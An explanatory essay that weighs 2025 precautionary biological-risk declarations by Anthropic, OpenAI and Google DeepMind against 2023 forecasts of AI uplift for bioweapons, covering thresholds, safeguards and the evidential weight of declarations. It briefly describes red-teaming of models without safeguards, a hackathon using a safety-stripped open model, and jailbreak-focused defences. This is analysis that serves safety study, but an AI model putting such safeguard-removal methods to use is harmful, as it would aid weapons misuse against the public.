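# Do the 2025 precautionary biological risk declarations confirm the 2023 forecasts of AI uplift?

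## What the 2023 warnings predicted

In 2023, as chatbots such as ChatGPT became popular, several AI researchers, biosecurity specialists and company heads warned that large language models, the text-trained AI systems behind these chatbots, might soon help people make biological weapons. The best-known warning came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who told a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that the danger could arrive within two to three years. In 2025, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI put models under their strictest biological safeguards to date, saying they could not rule out the danger.

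Some people take those decisions as proof that the warnings were right, while others draw the opposite lesson. Amodei comes close to the first view. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recalls that sceptics in 2023 thought the necessary information was all available on Google already, and that they later objected instead that models could not help from start to finish. By mid-2025, he writes, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, so the company tightened its safeguards.

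Others see the 2025 declarations only as caution. Anthropic itself has called its 2025 step "a precautionary decision". Doubters can also cite *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a June 2025 analysis in which the research group Epoch AI complained that many questions in one public test of dangerous knowledge resemble a science quiz more than real-world tasks.

The 2023 warnings were more carefully and more vaguely worded than many later accounts of them, so checking them against the 2025 declarations has to start with what they predicted.

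### Uplift, novices, thresholds and tacit knowledge

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. Researchers often give it as a ratio. If 10 people in 100 finish a task with a search engine, and 25 in 100 finish it when they also have a model, the uplift is 2.5. A high ratio does not mean that anyone succeeds at the task that matters. Anthropic reported in *Strategic warning for AI risk* that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices "some amount of uplift" over participants with no model, but even the best plan from a participant with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

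A novice is a person with little or no laboratory experience, but sources use the term for people with different levels of training. Some 2023 experiments involved students with no scientific training. Company thresholds usually refer to people with some basic technical education, and Amodei's essay describes someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology. Evidence about one group applies only loosely to the others.

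A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance. Once a model reaches it, the developer must add stronger safeguards. In his testimony, Amodei described a danger and gave a date, but he did not name a threshold, so later readers have had to decide what level of ability would match his warning.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, called the barrier it poses a crucial open question. He expected AI assistants to do little to replace muscle memory, such as the handling of a pipette. He thought they might well supply the small, unwritten adjustments to a protocol that an expert could explain, and the know-how that emerges only when specialists from several fields pool their knowledge. His historical example is Aum Shinrikyo,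 the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and the relevant written protocols but still failed. Sandbrink suggested that an assistant able to help with troubleshooting might have changed that. Much of the risk therefore depends on whether a model can help as an experienced colleague would or only as a better textbook would.

### Amodei's testimony

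In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei* (2023), Amodei grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. He described bias, privacy and misinformation as present risks. In two to three years, he expected a risk of people misusing systems that had become much better at science, and he singled out biology. He considered loss of control over highly autonomous systems a more distant risk.

His evidence was a study that Anthropic had run with biosecurity specialists over the previous six months. He told the senators that some steps in causing biological harm require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The team tested whether AI could fill in some of the harder steps, and found that the models of the time could, but "incompletely and unreliably".

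Anthropic gave more detail the next day in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Specialists had spent more than 150 hours trying to draw harmful output from a model (red teaming), using a private interface without the monitoring that ordinary users face. They sometimes got expert-level answers, rarely in most areas but more often in others, and saw signs that larger models did better. The company judged that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious user relative to internet access alone, and could let that user do things otherwise out of reach, though it thought both effects "likely small today". The experiments it wanted to run included measuring the speed-up against a search engine. The forecast was therefore based on expert judgement of a model's answers, not on a controlled measurement of uplift.

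Anthropic pointed out that harm often requires many accurate pieces of information rather than one alarming reply. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it gets all ten right 90% of the time. Because a modest gain per step can make a model much more reliable over a whole task, there is reason to take an extrapolation seriously even when it starts from patchy results.

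The extrapolation relied on the growth of computing. Amodei proposed to measure the power of an AI system, roughly, by multiplying the number of chips used to train it (growing two- to fivefold a year), the speed of those chips (doubling every one to two years) and the efficiency of the algorithms (doubling every year). His figures give growth of about 5.7 to 20 times a year, which is 32 to 400 times over two years and roughly 180 to 8,000 times over three. This very wide range covers only inputs, and Amodei offered no formula for converting growth in inputs into the number of biological steps that a model can newly explain. He had watched earlier models improve smoothly with scale, and he judged that their grasp of biology would improve in the same way.

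He concluded from this that, without appropriate guardrails and mitigations, there was a "substantial risk" that the systems of two to three years later would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces". He added that this "could greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" for a large-scale biological attack.

Amodei began dropping the qualifications the same afternoon. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that his spoken opening kept the "substantial risk" but left out the condition about guardrails. Under questioning he called the biological risks "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", and near the end he said he would "really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". He then restored the condition, warning of "a really bad time" if nothing restrained what people could do with AI. The Washington Times (2023) reported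 the substantial risk and the dates but not the guardrails, and IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reduced the forecast to a fear that AI could help create bioweapons "in as little as two years". It is fairest to hold Amodei to his prepared text, since he wrote it in advance and it includes all the conditions.

### Five parts of one forecast

That text combines a date, a capability, an effect on the number of capable people, a condition about guardrails and a hedge, and evidence can support some of these parts but not others.

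The forecast of two to three years from 25 July 2023 covers late July 2025 to late July 2026. Anthropic made its first declaration in May 2025, two months before that period began, which hardly counts as a miss. The looser spoken version of the forecast, "2025, 2026", still has a few weeks left as of the start of December 2026.

The capability is much harder to pin down, because "all the missing pieces" can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, the pieces are items of knowledge, and a model fills them in when it correctly answers questions that a Google search cannot. The broad reading includes everything that stands between a novice and a finished weapon, including tacit knowledge. Question sets and planning trials, in which people write plans for experts to grade, are relevant to the narrow reading. Only wet-lab trials, in which people do physical laboratory work, properly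 test the broad one. The narrow reading fits the 2023 text better, because Amodei introduced the problem as one of knowledge, though he also mentioned steps in "production processes".

By 2026 he had the broad reading in mind. His essay describes a model guiding a person of average ability through weeks or months of work, much as technical support helps somebody fix a computer. He thought models were close to having all the knowledge an attacker would need from start to finish, or "may already have reached" that point. He was more guarded about the whole process, writing that models were "likely now approaching" the point where, without safeguards, they could help a person with a technical degree outside biology through all of it. So six months into his own forecast window, he was not yet saying that the broad version had come true.

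The claim that the range of actors would "greatly" widen needs a starting figure as well as a ratio. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers already have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million other people have some technical education but lack those skills. If a model triples their chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, it adds 200 capable people, a very small increase on 30,000. If it triples their chance from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, it adds 20,000. The uplift is threefold in both cases, but the range of actors widens greatly only in the second.

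Amodei's prediction also assumed a world without appropriate safeguards, and by 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had added safeguards to the models in question. How those models then behaved in public cannot confirm or refute a forecast about what they would have done unprotected. Testers can still find out by working with a version that lacks the protections, as the specialists in Anthropic's 2023 study did. Amodei told the senators that bad actors might build their own system, steal one, or repurpose an openly released one. If a capable model circulates without protection, his condition is met, however careful Anthropic and OpenAI have been.

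Finally, Amodei attached no number to the hedge "substantial risk". Suppose he meant 30%, and that a sceptic at the time would have said 5%. The capability arriving on schedule would then have been six times as probable on Amodei's view as on the sceptic's, while its failure to arrive would have been only about 1.4 times as probable on the sceptic's view as on Amodei's (95% against 70%). Its arrival would therefore have been strong evidence for his view, and its absence only weak evidence against it. That is normal for a warning about something its author thinks less likely than not, but it means that a miss could never have settled the argument.

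Amodei's 2023 testimony was about how many people would have the technical capability for a biological attack, not whether one would happen. Many people who could do terrible things never try. In his 2026 essay, he treats this gap between what models make possible and what bad actors attempt as the best objection to his worries, and says he would bet against attacks following as soon as they became widely possible. The lack of any known mass biological attack using AI therefore does not refute the testimony, and an attack by an experienced virologist who used a chatbot only incidentally would not have confirmed it.

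Even a warning with this many qualifications can be proved wrong if one specifies in advance what would count against each part.

| Part of the forecast | True if | False if | Undecided if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date: late July 2025 to late July 2026 | A model with the capability existed by the end of the window | No such model existed by then | Developers suspected that one did and could not establish it |
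| Capability: "all the missing pieces" | With an unprotected model, novices get past every hard step, on paper (narrow reading) or at the bench (broad reading) | They still fail where novices without a model fail | Models pass knowledge tests, but nobody has run realistic enough trials with people |
| Actors: a greatly widened range | Enough novices become capable to enlarge the existing pool several times over | Only trained people benefit, or the gain starts from almost nothing | Trials yield a ratio but no credible starting rate |
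| Condition: no appropriate guardrails | Capable models are available with safeguards that are missing or easy to defeat | Every capable model sits behind safeguards that hold | Nobody knows how well the safeguards hold |
| Hedge: "substantial risk" | Good evidence from 2023 supported a sizeable probability | The same evidence supported only a remote one | People have nothing to go on except how things turned out |

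### The other warnings of 2023

Of the prominent warnings considered here, only Amodei's ties biological misuse to a date. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) made a bolder claim. ("Dual-use" describes technology that can serve good or harmful ends.) It concluded that once scientists have credibly identified a virus that could cause a pandemic, language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible", and it included among those who would gain access people who have barely worked in a laboratory, if at all. The paper states this as a prediction rather than a risk, but gives no date.

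The evidence came from a one-hour exercise in a class at MIT. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked chatbots to help them cause a pandemic, then reported what they had learned. Nobody did any laboratory work. Soice and colleagues called the exercise qualitative and conceded that chatbots "cannot yet" take a non-expert through the whole process, though they blamed this mainly on the lack of a publicly known virus that would cause a pandemic. The exercise does not measure uplift because, as Sandbrink pointed out, no group worked without chatbots, and the students could also use search engines.

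In October 2023 Gopal and colleagues predicted that releasing the weights of future, more capable models "will trigger the proliferation of capabilities sufficient to acquire" biological weapons, however good the original safeguards. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once they are published anyone can copy and alter them. Gopal and colleagues set no date, and thought that the models of the time had arguably not yet reached the point where open release does more harm than good. They ran a hackathon in which 17 participants, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, spent one to three hours with two versions of Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, one with its usual safeguards and one with them removed. No participant got enough information to obtain the virus that the organisers had set as a target, though one came very close.

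Gopal and colleagues also answered the objection that all of this information is already on the internet. They did not deny it, but argued that a model makes the information quick to find and easy to follow, and that people attempt things that look feasible. Amodei, by contrast, said that some of the knowledge could not be found on Google at all. A trial in which novices with a model finished the same work in half the time taken by novices without one would support Gopal and colleagues' claim but do little to support Amodei's.

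Sandbrink was the most cautious of the group, and hardly anything that happened in 2025 could have contradicted him. He wrote in June 2023, and repeated in a December revision, that language models may lower the barriers to biological misuse for non-experts, while specialised biological design tools would mostly extend what sophisticated groups can do. He described the risks as "still largely speculative" and asked for studies that measure uplift relative to internet access alone.

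Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, testified at the same hearing as Amodei. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) said current and upcoming systems were "likely to lower the barrier to entry" for dual-use research, and he expected a much broader set of non-experts to gain dangerous capabilities. He gave no date for this. He estimated that human-level AI was between a few years and a couple of decades away, and thought loss of control over AI systems could emerge in as little as a few years.

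These warnings overlap to a fair extent in their evidence and authorship. Bengio linked to Soice and colleagues as his example of non-experts getting dangerous biological advice from GPT-4, and Sandbrink cited the same one-hour classroom exercise at MIT as his example of what models could already do. Emily Soice and Kevin Esvelt, who wrote up that exercise with three colleagues, also co-wrote the hackathon paper. Anthropic's 150 hours of expert testing provided separate and larger evidence, but the company kept the details confidential because they were sensitive, so outsiders in 2023 had to take its interpretation largely on trust.

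## What developers declared in 2025, and under what rules

By mid-2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each set a capability threshold in a voluntary company policy. Amodei's testimony had not included one. The companies tested and judged their own models. Between May and August, each made a precautionary declaration: it concluded that a new model might be over the threshold and decided to apply the stronger safeguards, although it could not tell whether the model was over. A demonstrated finding would have required evidence that the model was over the threshold, which none of the three companies claimed to have.

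The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which large developers share safety work, reported in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that companies were converging on a similar threshold, "non-expert uplift". A model crosses it when it meaningfully cuts the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled attackers have traditionally needed. The Forum also described a numerical limit on risk, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. That would measure the danger directly, but the estimates behind it are too uncertain to use reliably. The companies' thresholds therefore use words like "significantly" and "meaningfully" instead of numbers, and the companies decide what those words require.

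### Anthropic's rule for models in doubt

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 it released all its models under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and defending it against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds protection against persistent misuse and against theft by sophisticated non-state attackers. A model needs ASL-3 once it reaches Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

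Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version effective 14 May, defines CBRN-3 as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic justified the threshold on the grounds that this ability "could greatly increase the number of actors" who could do such damage. That wording resembles Amodei's 2023 testimony, and CBRN-3 nearly restates his forecast as a threshold.

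In the report it published with Claude Opus 4, however, Anthropic described CBRN-3 as the ability to assist such people in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons. Help with any one of those would meet this description, while the policy seems to require help with the whole process.

To decide whether a model is over the threshold, staff first check whether it is notably more capable than the last model they fully tested. A model qualifies after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements in technique. If it qualifies, they assess it in full. They must make a compelling case that they have mapped the likely routes to harm, produce strong evidence from tests that the model lacks the necessary skills, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get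 useful results from a version without its safety training. Finally, they forecast how far the results might improve before the next round of tests.

The burden of proof is on those who argue that the model is safe. If they succeed, Anthropic treats the model as "sufficiently far below" the threshold and keeps it at ASL-2. If they fail, the company must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

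Anthropic designed this rule so that a declaration can come well before a model reaches the capability threshold. Assessors must consider both what the model can do when they assess it and what a moderately resourced group might get it to do in the following months by prompting it better, training it further or stealing it. A footnote to the policy allows for "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk.

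### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, the first time it had put a model under ASL-3. It had decided to do this before it knew whether the model needed it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) traces the decision to the period after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. The company had judged that model far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2, but had seen some improvement on proxy tasks for weapons work and expected later models to come near the threshold soon. It decided to protect its next top model so that the safeguards would be ready before they were necessary, and so that it could start correcting early the ones it expected to get wrong at first.

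Anthropic had another incentive to have ASL-3 safeguards ready that it did not list among its reasons. Without them, an unfavorable test result could have halted its work. Under its policy, if Anthropic has an ASL-3 model but no ASL-3 safeguards, it must quickly put equivalent interim measures in place. If it cannot, it must withdraw the model from use or, where the gap is in security, delete the weights. It must also stop training any model of equal or greater capability until its security is good enough.

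Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, and several outside specialists who tested it told Anthropic that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded from these results that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". In the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic called applying the standard "a precautionary, provisional action" and said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold.

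These documents give two reasons for the same step. Anthropic had already decided to protect its next top model whether or not it had established a need, and the tests left a doubt that its rule did not allow it to ignore. The reasons are compatible, and Anthropic said in its announcement that the policy lets it apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. But readers cannot tell from the ASL-3 label alone how much the test results contributed to it.

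One internal team at Anthropic wrote a report on Opus 4's abilities, and another reviewed and criticised it. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decided that the company could not clear the model. Amodei had forecast this kind of danger to the Senate less than two years earlier.

Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model, and it wrote that it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

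Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day, stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic found it more capable overall than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but judged its gains in the dangerous areas to be modest and below the level of concern. So Anthropic could still clear a new model through testing in May 2025, although its advance decision had covered only its most advanced model and put no pressure on the verdict for Sonnet 4.

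Anthropic also ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4, as its policy requires whenever it moves a model up to ASL-3. The relevant threshold, CBRN-4, concerns substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, which already have expert teams. Part of the evidence came from a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity, who spent two days questioning versions of the model without safeguards and found some uplift in at least one place but no overall advance on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's most definite conclusion about Opus 4 and weapons was therefore about experts, and it reached no conclusion about novices, the subject of the 2023 warnings.

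### The dispute over Anthropic's commitments

On the day of the release, critics accused Anthropic of dropping a promise. In its first scaling policy, in September 2023, the company had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but its May 2025 policy did not set out ASL-4 safeguards. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safeguards. Anthropic added that its current policy did define the abilities that would call for ASL-4. At least one critic then withdrew the charge. Others answered that Anthropic had promised more than a description of those abilities in 2023, because it had also committed to work out specific warning-sign tests before training an ASL-3 model.

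An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described the thresholds for ASL-4 as work still under way. Anthropic's list of changes shows that it added the CBRN-4 threshold, which concerns state weapons programmes, on 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before it released Opus 4. The safeguards were still undefined in the May version, in which Anthropic wrote only that it expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 protections and would explain those in a future update.

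The precautionary wording makes the complaint harder to settle. A promise that applies once a company reaches ASL-3 might never apply if the company only ever acts as though it has reached that level. Anthropic switched on the safeguards for Opus 4 either way, so users would have noticed no difference, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the company had broken its commitment or the commitment did not yet apply.

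Critics also complained that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security standard just before it first had to meet it. The policy change of 14 May, eight days before the release, narrowed the range of insiders against whom ASL-3 must protect a model's weights. The previous text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one also excluded any employee who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic wrote in the policy that it was committed to strengthening its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels. The criticism of the safeguards is reasonable, but it has no bearing on what Opus 4 could do.

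### ChatGPT Agent, June and July 2025

Before it had a model to declare, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach the level it calls High. According to the post, a model at this level in biology would be of real help to "novice actors with basic relevant training" trying to make a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI placed its models of the time, including its advanced reasoning model o3, below this level, although it had already given them early versions of the new safeguards.

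In the post, OpenAI conceded that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, and said it was still investing in wet-lab trials with novices. It said it would not "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding how much protection was enough.

The declaration came on 17 July, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for its user. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. It did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". OpenAI presented this as a choice, made on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of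 internal leaders, whereas Anthropic's rule would have required the precaution.

The definition of High also changed slightly between the June post and the July system card. The post defined a High model as one that helps novices with basic training create a biological or chemical threat. The system card left out basic training and referred instead to helping novices cause severe biological harm. A model could therefore meet the June definition but not the July one, since someone might manage to make a small quantity of a dangerous agent without being able to cause severe harm with it.

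OpenAI believed that a series of small gains could carry a model over the High threshold, even if each gain looked minor on its own. It wrote that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that ChatGPT Agent was an incremental improvement on them. This is a sensible precaution, because a developer that compares each model only with the one before may find every step too small to matter and never make a declaration. But the same reasoning leaves little to distinguish ChatGPT Agent from o3, which was not declared. Testers from SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, put the two at roughly the same level except on tasks that reward searching and combining many sources.

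The High label also covered chemical weapons. OpenAI had focused its testing on biological threats, which it considered potentially more severe, and used those results as its indicator for both. It also hired experts to test whether the model would help design new weapons. They rated none of the model's conversations as Critical, the level above High.

The next day, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* that the agent was the first OpenAI product to be rated High. The article said this rating means the model can give novices meaningful help, which OpenAI had been unable to establish, but it also quoted the company's caveat. It quoted Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who wrote that the idea that models only repeat what a search would find "may have been true in 2024" but no longer was. Barak called the risk "very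 real" but admitted that OpenAI "can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm. These remarks are consistent, since a person can be certain that a risk exists without being certain that the harm is possible, but headlines tend to include only the claim that the risk is real.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made a comparable declaration on 1 August under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published in February. The framework sets "critical capability levels" for several kinds of danger. A model reaches the level for CBRN weapons when it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", making the actor substantially more able to cause a mass casualty event than someone who uses no generative AI.

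Google also sets an alert threshold to flag models that may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company must assess how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response plan. If a model reaches the critical level, Google cannot make it generally available until an internal governance body has accepted a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

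Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covers a version of Gemini that works on several lines of reasoning in parallel. It states that the model had enough technical knowledge, in certain scenarios and at certain stages, to reach the alert threshold, and that the company needed further study to decide about the critical level. Later, the company writes that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the critical level, and that it had therefore taken "a precautionary approach". This is a stronger reason for acting than reaching the alert threshold, because that threshold is designed to give early warning and a model can reach it while still clearly below the critical level.

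Google DeepMind based its declaration mainly on the model's general capabilities and the judgement of 15 experts, eight from inside the company and seven from outside. The experts tried out attack scenarios with the model and estimated how much it would improve an attacker's chances. The company added that producing such weapons in the real world is difficult, and that the model did not consistently or completely enable progress through all the hardest steps. Google DeepMind had found that the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level in any area.

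| | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent, 17 July 2025 | Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | CBRN-3: significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons | High: meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm | CBRN uplift 1: significantly assist a low-resourced actor, who becomes substantially more able to cause mass casualties |
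| Trigger | Advance decision to protect the next top model, then clearly better results than Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Small gains on models already close to High | Alert threshold reached, mainly on expert judgement and general capabilities |
| Words used | "precautionary, provisional action" | no "definitive evidence"; "precautionary approach" | "cannot rule out"; "precautionary approach" |
| Ruled out | Need for ASL-4 in Opus 4; need for ASL-3 in Claude Sonnet 4 | High level for o3, as of June | Critical levels in areas other than CBRN |
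| Left open | Whether Opus 4 had passed CBRN-3, and whether the safeguards would stay | Whether the model could help a novice to this extent | Whether the model had reached the critical level |

The three declarations came within about ten weeks, but they are not independent, because SecureBio contributed to all three assessments. Anthropic consulted it, among other organisations, about how attacks might unfold. It also tested ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI and wrote one of the question sets on which Google DeepMind scored Deep Think. If SecureBio is wrong about what holds novices back, all three companies may share the mistake.

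### What the safeguards were, and what they cost

All three companies designed their safeguards around an attacker who needs a lot of help over a long time. Anthropic expected such a person to send dozens of queries over weeks or months. It therefore designed its new measures to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's defences, rather than to stop the model from answering a single question whose answer is easy to find elsewhere.

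Anthropic's main defence was a set of classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. It backed these up by monitoring past conversations, rewarding outsiders who report jailbreaks, and setting up a process for closing gaps quickly. Although CBRN-3 covers four kinds of weapon, Anthropic at first aimed the classifiers only at biological ones. It also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model weights. For example, a second person must approve any employee's access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy such a large file unnoticed. The security standard did not cover attacks by states that target the company directly.

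OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse to help with weapons and to avoid detailed practical instructions on dual-use biology. It added a classifier that identifies conversations about biology and a reasoning model that then determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI could also ban accounts and, in extreme cases, alert the police. Google DeepMind described similar blocking, monitoring and account bans. Its security already met the standard that its framework recommended for this critical level, so the declaration did not require it to strengthen protection of the model's weights.

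The burdens the companies reported were moderate. Anthropic said its classifiers needed "moderate" extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. Its security staff made up 5.2% of employees, near the bottom of the 5–10% that its policy had anticipated. OpenAI's restrictions also affected legitimate biologists, because it classed some work on vaccines and medicines as high-risk dual-use biology. It was building a programme to give vetted researchers fuller answers. Deep Think refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although Google DeepMind did not attribute this to the CBRN measures in particular.

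All three models went on sale with the safeguards in place. A company that wrongly declared a model dangerous would have used some computing power and staff time on unnecessary protection and frustrated some scientists, while one that wrongly cleared a model would have offered the public an assistant for weapons work without the safeguards designed to prevent that.

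## What a declaration made in doubt can prove

A precautionary declaration announces a decision, so its value as evidence depends on how the company decides. A hospital that isolates a patient with an unexplained fever has not diagnosed a contagious disease. Other patients can conclude very little from the isolation if the staff isolate everyone with a fever, but a great deal if the staff isolate people only after a positive test.

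The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a declaration supports a claim. It is how much more probable the declaration is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that a model is over the capability threshold, so the ratio is how often a company declares models that are over the threshold divided by how often it declares models that are not. A ratio of 1 should leave an observer's opinion unchanged, while a ratio of 20 should change it a lot.

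### A worked example with invented numbers

Nobody knows how often companies declare models that are in fact harmless, so the figures here are made up. Suppose that before any announcement an outside observer gives a new model a 50% chance of being clearly below the threshold, a 30% chance of being near it and a 20% chance of being over it. "Near" means below the threshold, but so close that tests may not show whether the model is over it.

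Suppose also that the company declares every model it cannot clear, which means 5% of the models clearly below the threshold, 70% of those near it and 95% of those over it. Out of 1,000 models, 500 are clearly below and lead to 25 declarations, 300 are near and lead to 210, and 200 are over and lead to 190. About 45% of the 425 declarations therefore concern a model that is over the threshold.

The declaration raises the observer's estimate that the model is "over" from 20% to 45%, and lowers the estimate that it is "clearly below" from 50% to 6%. "Near" is now the most likely state, at 49%. So a declaration under this rule is good evidence that a model is no longer plainly harmless. It is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because the company also declares most of the "near" models.

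The same announcement would mean something different under another rule. A company that declares only when it has demonstrated the danger might declare none of the models clearly below the threshold, 5% of those near it and 70% of those over it. A company that had largely decided to declare before testing might declare 60%, 90% and 100% of the same groups.

| Rule | Chance of declaring a model that is clearly below / near / over | Observer's estimate after a declaration: clearly below / near / over | Likelihood ratio, over against not over | Estimate of "over" if the company does not declare |
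|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare unless ruled out | 5% / 70% / 95% | 6% / 49% / 45% | 3.2 | 2% |
| Declare only if demonstrated | 0% / 5% / 70% | 0% / 10% / 90% | 37 | 7% |
| Largely decided beforehand | 60% / 90% / 100% | 39% / 35% / 26% | 1.4 | 0% |

The last column shows a drawback of waiting for proof. If a company declares whenever it is in doubt, its decision not to declare is very reassuring. Waiting for a demonstration would make its declarations stronger evidence, but its decision not to declare would be less reassuring.

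In biology, the absence of a declaration might be very weak evidence, since no company can ethically test whether its model can take a novice all the way to a working weapon. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?*, a forum post of June 2026, points out that anyone can deny that a model has crossed such a threshold by citing a single missing piece of the process. Suppose this problem cut the chance of a demonstration to 20% for models over the threshold and 1% for models near it. An observer who saw no declaration would then lower the estimated probability that a model was over the threshold only from 20% to 17%.

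How much a declaration proves also depends on what the reader believed beforehand. Someone might start by thinking there is an 80% chance that a model is clearly below the threshold, a 15% chance that it is near and a 5% chance that it is over. A declaration under "declare unless ruled out" would raise that 5% to 25%, so they would still think the model is probably not over the threshold.

Several declarations add less evidence than one might expect. If three companies followed that rule, tested equally capable models and made their mistakes independently, three declarations would raise the original observer's probability only from 20% to about 62%, because a model near the threshold has a good chance of triggering all three. The real companies also shared an adviser, SecureBio, so the true figure would be lower.

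### Which rule the companies followed

Anthropic's written policy is close to "declare unless ruled out". But the company had decided to protect its next top model before it finished testing it, so the declaration of Claude Opus 4 falls somewhere between that case and "largely decided beforehand". On the invented figures, the chance that Opus 4 was over the threshold is between 26% and 45%, and outsiders can't tell where in that range it belongs.

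Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision in a TIME interview on 22 May 2025, the day of the release, which Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. If the company was unsure whether it could rule out the risk, he said, "we want to bias towards caution". He added, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". He also said that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID, and that Anthropic's modelling "suggests that this might be possible". These remarks are consistent if Anthropic believed that Opus 4 was either near the threshold or over it but could not tell which, and an outside observer cannot tell from this example either.

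In one of Anthropic's own tests, people who planned a weapons acquisition on paper scored 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 as without it. *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 essay on when AI might cross dangerous thresholds, notes that Anthropic considered this gain small enough to keep the risk acceptable but too large to rule out the need for ASL-3. The declaration depended on the rule, because the same result would have led to no declaration under "declare only if demonstrated".

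OpenAI described its precaution as a choice, so outsiders know even less about how readily it makes such declarations. Boaz Barak, a member of its technical staff, said in July 2025 that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT Agent without extensive safeguards, as Nolan reported. The remark shows that Barak was willing to act without proof, but not how likely he thought the danger was. Someone could hold the same view while thinking the danger only 10% likely.

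When it later revised its policy, Anthropic conceded that predefined thresholds had not worked quite as it had hoped and described a "zone of ambiguity", as AiNews reported in *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review*. All three 2025 declarations were made in that zone.

### Who claims vindication

Few people have said outright that the 2025 declarations proved the 2023 warnings right. Amodei comes closest among prominent figures, but he mainly argues that the sceptics had to change their objections.

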